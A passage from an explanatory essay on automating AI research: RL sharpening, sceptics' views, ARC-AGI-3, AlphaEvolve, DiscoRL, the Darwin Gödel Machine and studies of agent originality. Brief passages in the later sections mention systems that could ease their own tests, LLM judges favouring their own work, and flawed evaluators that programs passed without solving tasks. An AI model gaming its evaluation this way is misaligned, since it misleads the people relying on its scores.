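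The fall in pass@k may also be partly a side effect of training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on answers it already favours. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems the model had failed to solve in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

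Chen's team also found that during ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) attributes sharpening to the fine-tuning on worked solutions that usually comes before RL. Applying RL directly to a 1-billion-parameter base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and sharpening appeared only when fine-tuning came first. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue's mathematics experiments also applied RL directly to base models and still found sharpening. In many of Yue's comparisons, the base model overtook the RL-trained model only after more than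 32 attempts, so Bansal's test could have missed the effect.

The broadest recent comparison, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), favours the sceptics. It tested 14 base models and their finished versions on three sets of agent tasks. In 36 of the 42 pairings of model and task set, the finished version gained less from extra attempts than the base model did. On a simulated shopping site, one base model with 31 billion parameters solved over 85 per cent of tasks within 128 attempts, while its finished version solved 56 per cent. The main comparison turned off the finished models' long reasoning before answering, so it may understate what they can do.

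Shen's experiment with models trained on human chess games partly supported both sides. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

Even if RL only sharpens models, making them more reliable at what they can already do, it could let them complete long projects that the base model would never complete in practice, including much of the routine work of AI research. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will finish about one task in a million. If RL raises its success rate to 99 per cent a step, it will finish about 82 per cent of them. The trade-off is less attractive for invention, because a laboratory with a good test needs only one success among many attempts, and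 sharpening removes some of the rare successes. These experiments all used models with at most 35 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what RL does at the scale of the leading systems.

### New paradigms arrive without a score

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can score easily and reliably, and a new paradigm rarely comes with such a score. The victory of AlexNet, a neural network, depended on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that did not exist before 2009. In the two decades before that, rival methods had often matched or beaten neural networks on the smaller tests then in use. An automated researcher rewarded for results on those tests might well have learned to avoid neural networks.

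AI research is better placed than most sciences because it has a fairly general score, prediction error, that is easy to compute. An agent can train a new design at several small sizes, plot the error against compute and look for a steeper slope, much as Gundlach's team did with the transformer. But this works only if the new method predicts text. A system that learned from video or from acting in the world could be a better route to intelligence and still do badly on this test.

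Partial credit can also guide a search, but when Sun's team used it throughout their experiment, progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct. The team could write test cases because they knew what a correct program should do. Test cases are much harder to write for a paradigm that nobody has thought of.

The best reply to this argument is that people can't quickly score new paradigms either. They rely on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and they develop it on smaller problems where feedback comes sooner. Models might do the same if skills learned on scored tasks carry over to unscored ones. There is some evidence that skills carry over between similar tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that an Nvidia model trained on tasks built by experts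 went on to pass some tasks in public software benchmarks that it had previously failed on every attempt. But these were also programming tasks with automatic tests, which are very different from choosing a research direction.

### Learning after training, and from few examples

Developers normally freeze an LLM's parameters after training. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently processing, but when a session ends it keeps only the notes its software saves. Working on a problem for three years changes how a human researcher thinks, but an LLM that spends the equivalent time on it ends with the same parameters and a longer set of notes.

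LLMs also need far more examples than people do. A child typically meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is at least 100,000 times as much text. This comparison overstates the difference, since children also learn by sight and touch and start with brains shaped by evolution, but the gap is so large that it would remain after some correction. Needing so many examples could limit invention because a new field has few to learn from.

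One remedy is to train the model again on what it has found. Developers release new versions every few months, so the system as a whole learns, but slowly and at great expense. Quicker updates are difficult. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could not add missing reasoning skills to a pretrained model unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. A model that made a conceptual breakthrough might therefore be unable to absorb it fully until its developers trained a successor.

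The better reply is that a model may not need to change its parameters. If it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar problem within its context, then developers do the enormous work of pretraining only once, and what matters is how efficiently the model learns the new problem. Notes may also be enough for much research, since human science depends heavily on written records. It is harder to judge whether they are enough for a new paradigm, because such ideas often begin as hunches that nobody could have written down clearly.

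### What a model can learn from its own output

If human text is running short, developers can have models write more. The objection is that such text contains nothing new, and information theory gives it a precise form. Let W be a fact about the world, M a model and Y the text that the model writes. Y depends on W only through M, so

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The text cannot reveal more about the fact than the model already did. In practice the result can be worse than no gain. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare content gradually disappears.

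The inequality no longer applies once something outside the model judges its output. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a checker that picks it out supplies about ten bits of information, enough to single out one possibility among 1,024. In Bansal's experiment, for example, RL at an early stage of pretraining raised the model's first-try accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent, and the only outside help was a reward for reaching the right answer in the right format.

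A few worked solutions from outside the model can also restart stalled learning. Cai and colleagues gave their models about 20 solutions in each of three rounds, all for problems at the edge of the models' ability, and followed each round with RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a model can gain useful knowledge without gaining information in this technical sense. The theorems of geometry all follow from its axioms, yet mathematicians needed centuries to find many of them. A model that reasons from what it knows can likewise reach conclusions it could not have stated before. More importantly for AI research, agents can run experiments, which bring in new information from outside. Their progress then depends on how much each experiment costs and how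 clearly it answers the question, so the missing score is still a problem.

### What the leading sceptics claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text is the wrong training data. He has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have from text. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn a model of the world by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company pursuing this approach. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider LLMs a viable path to human-level intelligence.

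Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, objects to imitation itself. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that they could use to correct themselves. He expects agents that learn continually from their own experience to overtake LLMs. He and LeCun agree much more about the problem than about the solution, since LeCun would use RL as little as possible.

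Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a narrower claim. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people and that the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. On this view, capability would keep rising without ever including the missing ability, so there would be no ceiling in the strict sense.

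Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, sees several engineering problems that are hard but solvable. In October 2025 he told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, was about a decade away. He complained that models do not keep learning, that RL extracts very little information from a long attempt when it scores only the outcome, and that a model's own writing is too uniform to be good training material.

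The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* predicted that scaling alone would not produce reliable reasoning. He has since said that some recent progress supports his view, because LLMs that write and run code are using symbolic tools. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, was AGI.

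None of the five says that machines in general have a ceiling. All five think present methods lack something, but LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies to find it, and Sutskever has suggested that a system that learns as people do could be 5 to 20 years away. Their views therefore give little support to another of the ceiling scenario's four claims, that people will not soon supply the missing idea.

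### Earlier ceilings and ARC-AGI-3

Some correct claims about ceilings have still misled people about the future. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, a neural network with a single trainable layer, cannot compute certain simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. But networks with more layers can compute it, and by the 1980s researchers had a practical way to train them.

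Other claims were wrong. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a distant successor of GPT-3 would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly. He had assumed that LLMs could not infer from text the facts that people find too obvious to write down.

Developers have also changed their methods during this debate. The systems that Marcus criticised in 2022 mostly predicted text, whereas those of 2026 have had extensive RL and can use tools. A sceptic can fairly say that the old method had a limit and that developers got past it by adding RL and tool use. But if additions of this size keep working, we can infer little about the limit of the paradigm from the limit of any one version.

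The ARC benchmarks are a striking recent case. François Chollet, then a Google researcher, created the first in 2019 as a set of visual puzzles that a model could not solve by memory alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. By the end of that year, o3, an OpenAI model trained with RL to reason at length, had scored over 75 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is harder. It requires agents to explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

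When the ARC Prize foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, the software that connects any developer's model to the games and lets it carry notes forward. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. Between the two models, the score on the Standard harness rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

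An apparent ceiling in a model's scores can reflect its harness, the software used to run it, as much as its abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

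Within six months of the March score, Astra showed that LLMs could learn unfamiliar rules. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, which weakens the argument that LLMs always need far more examples than people. ARC Prize observed it writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, so it was building a small model of an unfamiliar world. LeCun could reply that these worlds are simple and that a kitchen is much harder to model. Still, the result is strong evidence against a ceiling just above the abilities of early 2026.

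The rise in scores is much weaker evidence that Astra could invent a new way to build AI. Someone designed each game to have a solution that people can find, and the agent learns quickly whether a move worked. A researcher looking for a new paradigm does not know whether a solution exists, and may need months and a large training run to test a single idea. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also practise on similar games, but nobody can build a practice set of undiscovered paradigms. The rise measures what AI companies, with their staff and tools, could achieve by improving current methods, not whether the models could have found those improvements themselves.

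## What new AI techniques has automated search discovered?

Researchers have used computers to search for better AI methods for about a decade, and some of the results are in everyday use. Almost all of these searches use the same loop. People define a space of candidate programs and a way to score them. A proposer changes one or more earlier candidates, an evaluator runs and scores the new ones, and a selection rule picks candidates for the proposer to change next.

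To find a better optimiser, for instance, the proposer might delete one line of an existing one. The evaluator would train a small network with the altered version and measure the prediction error, and the selection rule would keep the change if the error fell. Such a search could miss a radically new method because the search space does not include it, the proposer never generates it, or the evaluator gives it a low score.

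### Early searches and what became of them

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others, an approach known as neural architecture search. They fixed the training method and the set of available parts, and the search chose the sizes of the parts and some of the connections between them. Its best image classifier roughly matched the best hand-made designs. Developers adopted some designs found later, such as EfficientNet (2019), mainly where they wanted vision networks that needed little computation. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading search methods on standard tests, which suggests that much of those methods' success came from the researchers' choice of which options to search.

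A related automated search at Google in 2017 looked for activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. The search found one, named Swish, that Llama and many other LLMs now use in their layers. Swish may be the most widely adopted discovery from automated search, but other researchers had already proposed nearly the same formula by hand.

AutoML-Zero (2020), also from Google, started with empty programs instead of a menu. Random mutations added elementary operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. The search rediscovered linear models, then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error. The demonstration was impressive, but it gave developers nothing new to adopt because they had been using these methods for decades.

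Lion (2023) came from a Google search that started with AdamW, the usual optimiser for LLMs. Let g be the gradient, which tells the optimiser how changing each parameter would change the error, and let m be a running average of past gradients. Leaving aside a standard term that shrinks the parameters, Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, against the direction given by

sign(βm + (1 − β)g)

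where β sets how much weight the past gets. AdamW also tracks an average of squared gradients, so Lion needs less memory. Updating by sign alone was already a known idea, and the researchers simplified the evolved program by hand. They reported up to a fivefold saving of compute in pretraining an image model, with smaller gains on language. Google used Lion in some advertising systems, but most LLM developers kept AdamW. When Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it used a version of Muon, an optimiser that people had designed.

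In DiscoPOP (2024), an LLM proposed loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. The researchers trained a model with each one and gave the LLM the score. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the best loss function as a state-of-the-art algorithm that an LLM discovered and wrote entirely by itself. It recombines two familiar losses, the logistic and the exponential, by blending them. An open-source training library offers it as an option, but it has not become a standard method.

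### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing costs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses LLMs to edit much larger programs. People define "what" the program should achieve, and the system works out "how" (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user writes a function that scores any candidate program, supplies a complete starting program, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change.

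In each round, AlphaEvolve prompts an LLM with a parent program from its database, along with several other past programs and their scores. The LLM replies with edits, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the database stores the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of LLM samples and evolved 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, can evolve hundreds of lines, and can use about 100 compute-hours to test each candidate.

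Novikov's team applied it to four parts of Google's computing system:

- For data centres, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. DeepMind's announcement in May 2025 put the saving at 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- For LLM training, it found better ways to split large matrix multiplications into pieces. These made one important routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
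- For Google's AI chips, it simplified an arithmetic circuit without changing what the circuit computes.
- For transformers, it sped up a low-level routine that calculates attention by up to 32.5 per cent.

AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train the family of LLMs that it runs on, which is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense. But the improvement was very small. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and at that rate the field as a whole gains 1 per cent about every three days. All four discoveries make existing calculations more efficient without changing how an LLM learns. They are valuable because Google runs these calculations constantly, and because the search did in days what had taken engineers months.

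AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one, VAD-CFR, for games with hidden information, such as poker. It uses regret minimisation, in which players learn by shifting towards the choices that would have done better in the past. VAD-CFR adjusts the weight given to past results according to how volatile the learning has been. It beat leading earlier methods, but it is a refinement of the known family of regret-minimisation algorithms.

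A final program does not show how much of a gain came from new structure and how much from better settings, so Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems. The most common kind of edit was tuning numerical settings. About 30 per cent of the lines the LLMs added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Changes to a program's overall design were less common but more likely than other edits to raise the score.

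The researchers then took programs from midway through mathematics runs and tuned only their numbers, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. So ordinary tuning could have achieved most of what the later stages of these runs did, although the LLMs may have found useful structure earlier. Each run had only 100 steps, and none of the tasks involved designing an AI method, so the result may not apply to AlphaEvolve's largest projects.

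### A reinforcement-learning rule that nobody wrote

AlphaEvolve's LLMs were trained on a great deal of text about existing algorithms, but another DeepMind project searched without that help. In *disco rl*, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarise their *Nature* work on discovering the rule by which an RL agent learns.

An RL agent usually makes predictions to help it learn. The best-known kind is a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. People normally decide what the agent should predict and write the equation that updates those predictions. In the DeepMind system, called DiscoRL, the agents also make predictions that have no assigned meaning, and a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the hand-written equation. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the updates it produces are useless at first.

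The system learns at two levels. Let θ stand for an agent's parameters and η for the meta-network's. In simplified form, the agent first updates itself using the loss L that the meta-network defines, and the system then adjusts the meta-network to increase J, the reward that the updated agent earns:

θ′ = θ − a∇L(θ; η)

η′ = η + b∇J(θ′)

Here a and b are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ in the first line and η in the second. Because θ′ depends on η, the system can use the second gradient to calculate how a small change in the learning rule would have changed the agent's later success. It does this for hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all sharing one meta-network.

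The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari video games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a reader's summary from 2026, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than the scores of the hand-designed rules it was compared with. The score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

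Disco57's success on Atari may partly reflect fitting to those games, since it was discovered on them, although people have also spent years refining their own rules on Atari. Results on other games are better evidence. Without further adjustment, Disco57 trained capable agents on two collections of games that had not been used to discover it. The team then added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that performance rose with the number and variety of training environments.

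### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) searches for improvements to an AI agent's own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are not feasible for realistic systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these proofs with tests on programming benchmarks.

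Zhang's team kept the LLM, the benchmarks and the selection rule fixed, but the search could change any of the code around the LLM, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. The search began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of itself. The new agent then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

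After 80 iterations, the coding agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The search added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages of text, whereas the original agent had to handle whole files. It also made the agent attempt a problem several times and ask an LLM to pick the best answer. Designers of coding agents already knew of such features, and the best agent did about as well as the best open-source one that people had built for SWE-bench.

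One comparison supports the idea of self-amplification. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, instead of letting improved agents modify themselves, progress soon tapered off. In this setting, better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. The new code helped other LLMs too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems in the test, and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But the improvements could not go beyond what the LLM could do with good tools, and the team left retraining the LLM to future work.

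Later systems let the search change more of the loop:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, judges an agent by the success of its descendants. This can preserve a mediocre agent that leads to good ones.
- Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications, which the DGM could not, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).
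- ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover update the LLM's parameters while it works on a problem, so what it learns no longer has to fit into its context.
- ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, found a new loss function that improves mixture-of-experts models by spreading work among the sub-networks.

Of these discoveries, only the one from ShinkaEvolve changes how LLMs are pretrained, and it adjusts one term in an existing training recipe.

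In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) hand more of the search to a coding agent. They argue that people should not choose the selection rule in advance, so they let the agent decide which past attempts to study, which experiments to run and when to abandon a direction. Its programs would have won seven past programming contests against human entrants, and it matched or beat every baseline using the same LLM on eleven mathematical and systems tasks. The 24 test problems included fast chip code, mathematics and biological data, but none involved finding a new way to train a model. The agent also did not control the evaluator. The researchers had to correct several evaluators from earlier work because flaws let programs score highly without solving the problem.

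### Which layer do these systems change?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves:

| Category | What changes | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement during use | Outputs, agent code, or sometimes parameters | 393 | 31% |
| Improvement through training | Parameters, using data or rewards the system generates | 340 | 27% |
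| Self-evaluation | The tests and judges that define "better" | 318 | 25% |
| Automated research | Algorithms, experiments and the research process | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety | No single layer | 60 | 5% |

The DGM belongs in the first category because it changes agent code, while a model that trains on its own solutions belongs in the second. Searches for new learning methods mostly fall under automated research, which also includes systems that write whole papers, such as The AI Scientist, and programs that search for mathematical objects. Work on learning methods is therefore a small part of the literature.

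These figures measure activity, and a single successful paper in the smallest category could matter more than hundreds in the largest. They are also approximate. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that the survey's map relies on keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts. Chen and colleagues deliberately added papers on self-evaluation, which raises that topic's share, and they estimate that about one in seven of the 379 papers they added later were off-topic. The survey also cannot count AI companies' unpublished work.

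Nearly all the systems in the survey improve against a standard that they cannot change. In the *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) census of 45 self-improving systems, 31 used a standard that a machine could check exactly, such as a set of software tests, and 14 used a more open one, such as a reward from an environment.

### Was any of these finds radically new?

The DeepMind learning rule has the best claim to being a new technique. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper from the same line of work, called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to ideas as basic as the value function. The 2025 rule partly answers this. Some of its predictions carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent will be in its future choices. Nobody programmed the meta-network to track these things. It also began with random parameters and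 no information from research papers, so it could not have copied the idea from them.

A sceptic can reply that people supplied the search space and the score. The DeepMind team decided that agents should make predictions with no preset meaning and that a neural network should define how to update them. They kept ordinary value estimates alongside these predictions, chose the games and built the machinery for calculating the second gradient. The rule is best described as one or more new components inside a framework that people designed, which puts it between tuning and a new paradigm. It is still unclear whether the rule opens a new line of progress. It was tested only on games and simulated worlds, and it consists of a trained network's parameters, which are much harder for other researchers to build on than an equation.

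If applied too strictly, the sceptic's objection would also count against human inventions. The inventors of attention inherited both the practice of training networks by gradient descent and a standard score for translations. A better test is how much of the answer the problem's designers had already provided. They provide most of an image classifier if they give the search a menu of image-processing parts, but almost none of it if the search starts from an empty Python file.

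AlphaEvolve and the DGM already search over Python programs, which can express any algorithm, but good algorithms are hard to find in such a wide space. AutoML-Zero used random mutations and needed a huge search to reach methods from the 1980s. LLMs make a wide space manageable by proposing programs that look sensible, but they learned what looks sensible from human work. Searching a wider space may therefore require a guide that leads back to familiar ideas. The search that produced DeepMind's learning rule avoided this problem because it was guided by a gradient, but it had to use a narrower space.

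*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested whether a more scientific procedure could help an LLM get past familiar ideas. An agent formed a hypothesis, predicted the result, wrote code and compared the outcome with its prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent tried to cause a paradigm shift by questioning an assumption and drawing inspiration from an unrelated field. The system's program for finding patterns in DNA outscored a standard tool and ran 11 times faster.

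Smith then removed parts of the procedure, following a preregistered plan. Seven of the ten versions did no better than repeatedly asking the same LLM for a fresh program and keeping good ones. The full procedure did worse than this, at seven to eight times the cost, and the paradigm-shift prompts helped no more than a simple control. He concluded that such systems sample, select and remix what the model learned in training. One researcher's experiment on one biological problem can't justify a conclusion that broad, but the result counts against the hope that telling an LLM to think radically will make it do so.

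People can also widen the range of problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, which generates tasks such as designing a loss function for image recognition. It divides a learning system into modules and lets the agent rewrite some of them. If a field has m modules, d datasets and b versions of the basic code, the number of tasks is

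6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 is three possible goals times two starting points. The first bracket counts the ways to make at least one module editable. The second counts the ways to use some datasets for development, hold others back for testing and leave out the rest. One version of the code with three modules and four datasets gives 2,100 tasks, and DiscoGen as a whole offers billions.

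The hidden test datasets make it harder to mistake a trick that suits one dataset for a general method. Goldie and colleagues found that algorithms often did worse on them than on the datasets used for development. Agents can also start with empty modules, which may help, because an earlier benchmark supplied complete programs and agents mostly resorted to tuning them. But people still chose the modules, so an agent that may rewrite only the loss function cannot design a system that learns without one. Making more modules editable reduces this limitation, and letting the agent replace the whole program would remove it.

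The objection about the score would still apply. Designing a score can take more human skill than it seems. AlphaEvolve's users have to provide their own scoring function, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using it for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Learning how to state the problem was, in effect, part of the research.

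Letting the system write its own score would answer the objection, but the system could then make the test easier instead of improving itself. LLM judges, for example, tend to favour longer answers and their own work. An outside check could prevent this, but it would be another score supplied by people. It would be fairer to ask that the system devise a new test that people later find useful, as computer-vision researchers did with ImageNet.

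## How original are the methods that AI agents design?

Discoveries such as Lion and DeepMind's learning rule are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they show automated search at its best, not how original an AI agent's work usually is. Measuring that requires collecting hundreds of methods, including dull ones, and judging them all by the same standard. Three groups of researchers did this in August 2026. Two found that agents mostly reuse known techniques. The third found a fair amount of novelty, but it brought no benefit. These results don't establish that agents cannot invent, partly because they provide little evidence of whether people in the same position would have been more original.

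### Distance from the nearest human design

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents six standard machine-learning tasks. The agents had to recognise bird species, detect emotions in short texts, classify papers in a citation network, predict links in a network of proteins, and make two kinds of forecast. The researchers also collected 327 human methods for these tasks and broke each one into modules, such as the type of network and the loss function. LLMs drafted the list of modules for each task, and human experts corrected it.

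A method's design then becomes a list of choices, one per module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ. To place an agent's method a, the researchers measured its distance from the nearest method h in the human collection H:

d(a, H) = min over h in H of Σᵥ [xᵥ(a) ≠ xᵥ(h)]

Here xᵥ(a) is the choice that a makes in module v, and the square bracket equals 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. In this invented example, an agent designs a bird classifier and the collection holds only two human methods:

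| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Crop to the bird | Keep whole image | Crop to the bird |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer | Transformer |
| Loss function | Standard | Contrastive | Standard |
| Prediction | One model | One model | Average of five models |

The agent's method differs from A in two modules and from B in three, so its distance from human work is 2. If it had used one model for its predictions, the distance would be 1, even though every part would have come from A or B. An agent that copied A but invented an entirely new loss function would also be at distance 1. The measure counts how many modules differ and ignores how new or important each difference is. Replacing recurrence with attention might count as a change to a single module. Learning rates and other settings don't count, so a tuned copy of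 a human method is at distance 0.

When an agent made a choice that was not in any human method, Yang's team added that choice to the module's list. They counted a method as outside the space only if it did not fit the modules at all.

Three of the agents were Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running different LLMs. The others were OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and MLEvolve, an academic system that evolves machine-learning programs. Each agent attempted each task twice, once with a folder of human papers and code and once without, which makes 72 configurations. In each one, the agent had up to 24 hours on one Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and could submit up to ten solutions.

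The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, eight of them on the emotion task. Their designs stayed close to human ones. Of the methods they submitted, 45.3 per cent had the same design as a human method, and 73.7 per cent differed from the nearest one in at most one module. Only 23 methods (3.2 per cent) fell outside the space, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task. The agents also repeated designs, with only three or four distinct ones among the solutions from a typical configuration.

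In all ten successful configurations, the best method was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Ensembles are an old and dependable way to gain a little accuracy. But about 12 per cent of the module choices in these best methods appeared in no human method, compared with 4.7 per cent for agents' methods inside the space generally. The best weather forecaster differed from its nearest human neighbour in three modules, and its error was 4.6 per cent below the human record. Some departures from human practice evidently helped, although most of the successes came from one task and may reflect its peculiarities.

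MLEvolve's methods were less like human designs than those of the other five agents. Only 16.4 per cent were within one module of a human design, compared with at least 68 per cent for each of the others. Another 57.2 per cent of MLEvolve's methods differed in three modules or more. These larger differences did not bring better scores. MLEvolve beat the human record once, on the emotion task, and had the worst average ranking of the six agents.

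MLEvolve and Codex both ran on GPT-5.5, so the LLM alone cannot explain why most agents stayed close to human designs. The surrounding software can lead the same LLM to produce designs much less like human ones, but MLEvolve lacked a way to make that difference useful. MLEvolve was also the only agent that could not search the internet. This was probably a small disadvantage, because the other five looked online for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations.

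Agents with the folder of human work also mostly ignored it, opening 5.4 per cent of the references. When their design matched a human one, they had usually not looked it up. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on what the LLMs had learned in pretraining. This fits the sceptical view that LLMs reproduce the literature, but an experienced engineer with a day to work would also start from remembered methods.

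### Three novel solutions out of 252

Module counts cannot distinguish a clever idea from an arbitrary change, so *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) judged the ideas themselves. It tested seven LLMs on 36 tasks, each with a weak but working program to improve, an automatic scorer and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Seven tasks involved developing models, and the others were puzzles or required faster code, including code for graphics chips. Each LLM attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of the three attempts, for a total of 252 solutions.

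Claude Opus 4.8 then read the changes to the code, the history of saved versions and the agent's journal, and put each solution into one of eight categories, such as tuning, replacing a naive program with a textbook algorithm, or stacking several known improvements. A solution counted as novel only if its core idea was clearly outside the standard techniques for that task, for example because it imported a method from another field or turned the task into a different kind of problem. A faster or more elegant version of a textbook method did not count, however many known tricks it combined. Li's team told Claude to answer "not novel" when in doubt, and people reviewed every solution it called novel.

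Only three solutions, or 1.2 per cent, passed:

- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its program estimated how the image was moving and shifted the existing picture accordingly.
- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored parameters. The standard approach uses gradients to find damaging bits. LongCat identified a handful of bits in the normalisation layers that acted as a chokepoint for the whole network.
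- GLM-5.2 designed a logic circuit that compares numbers without any spare bits for intermediate results, by combining gates that swap bits with a standard way of writing logical formulas.

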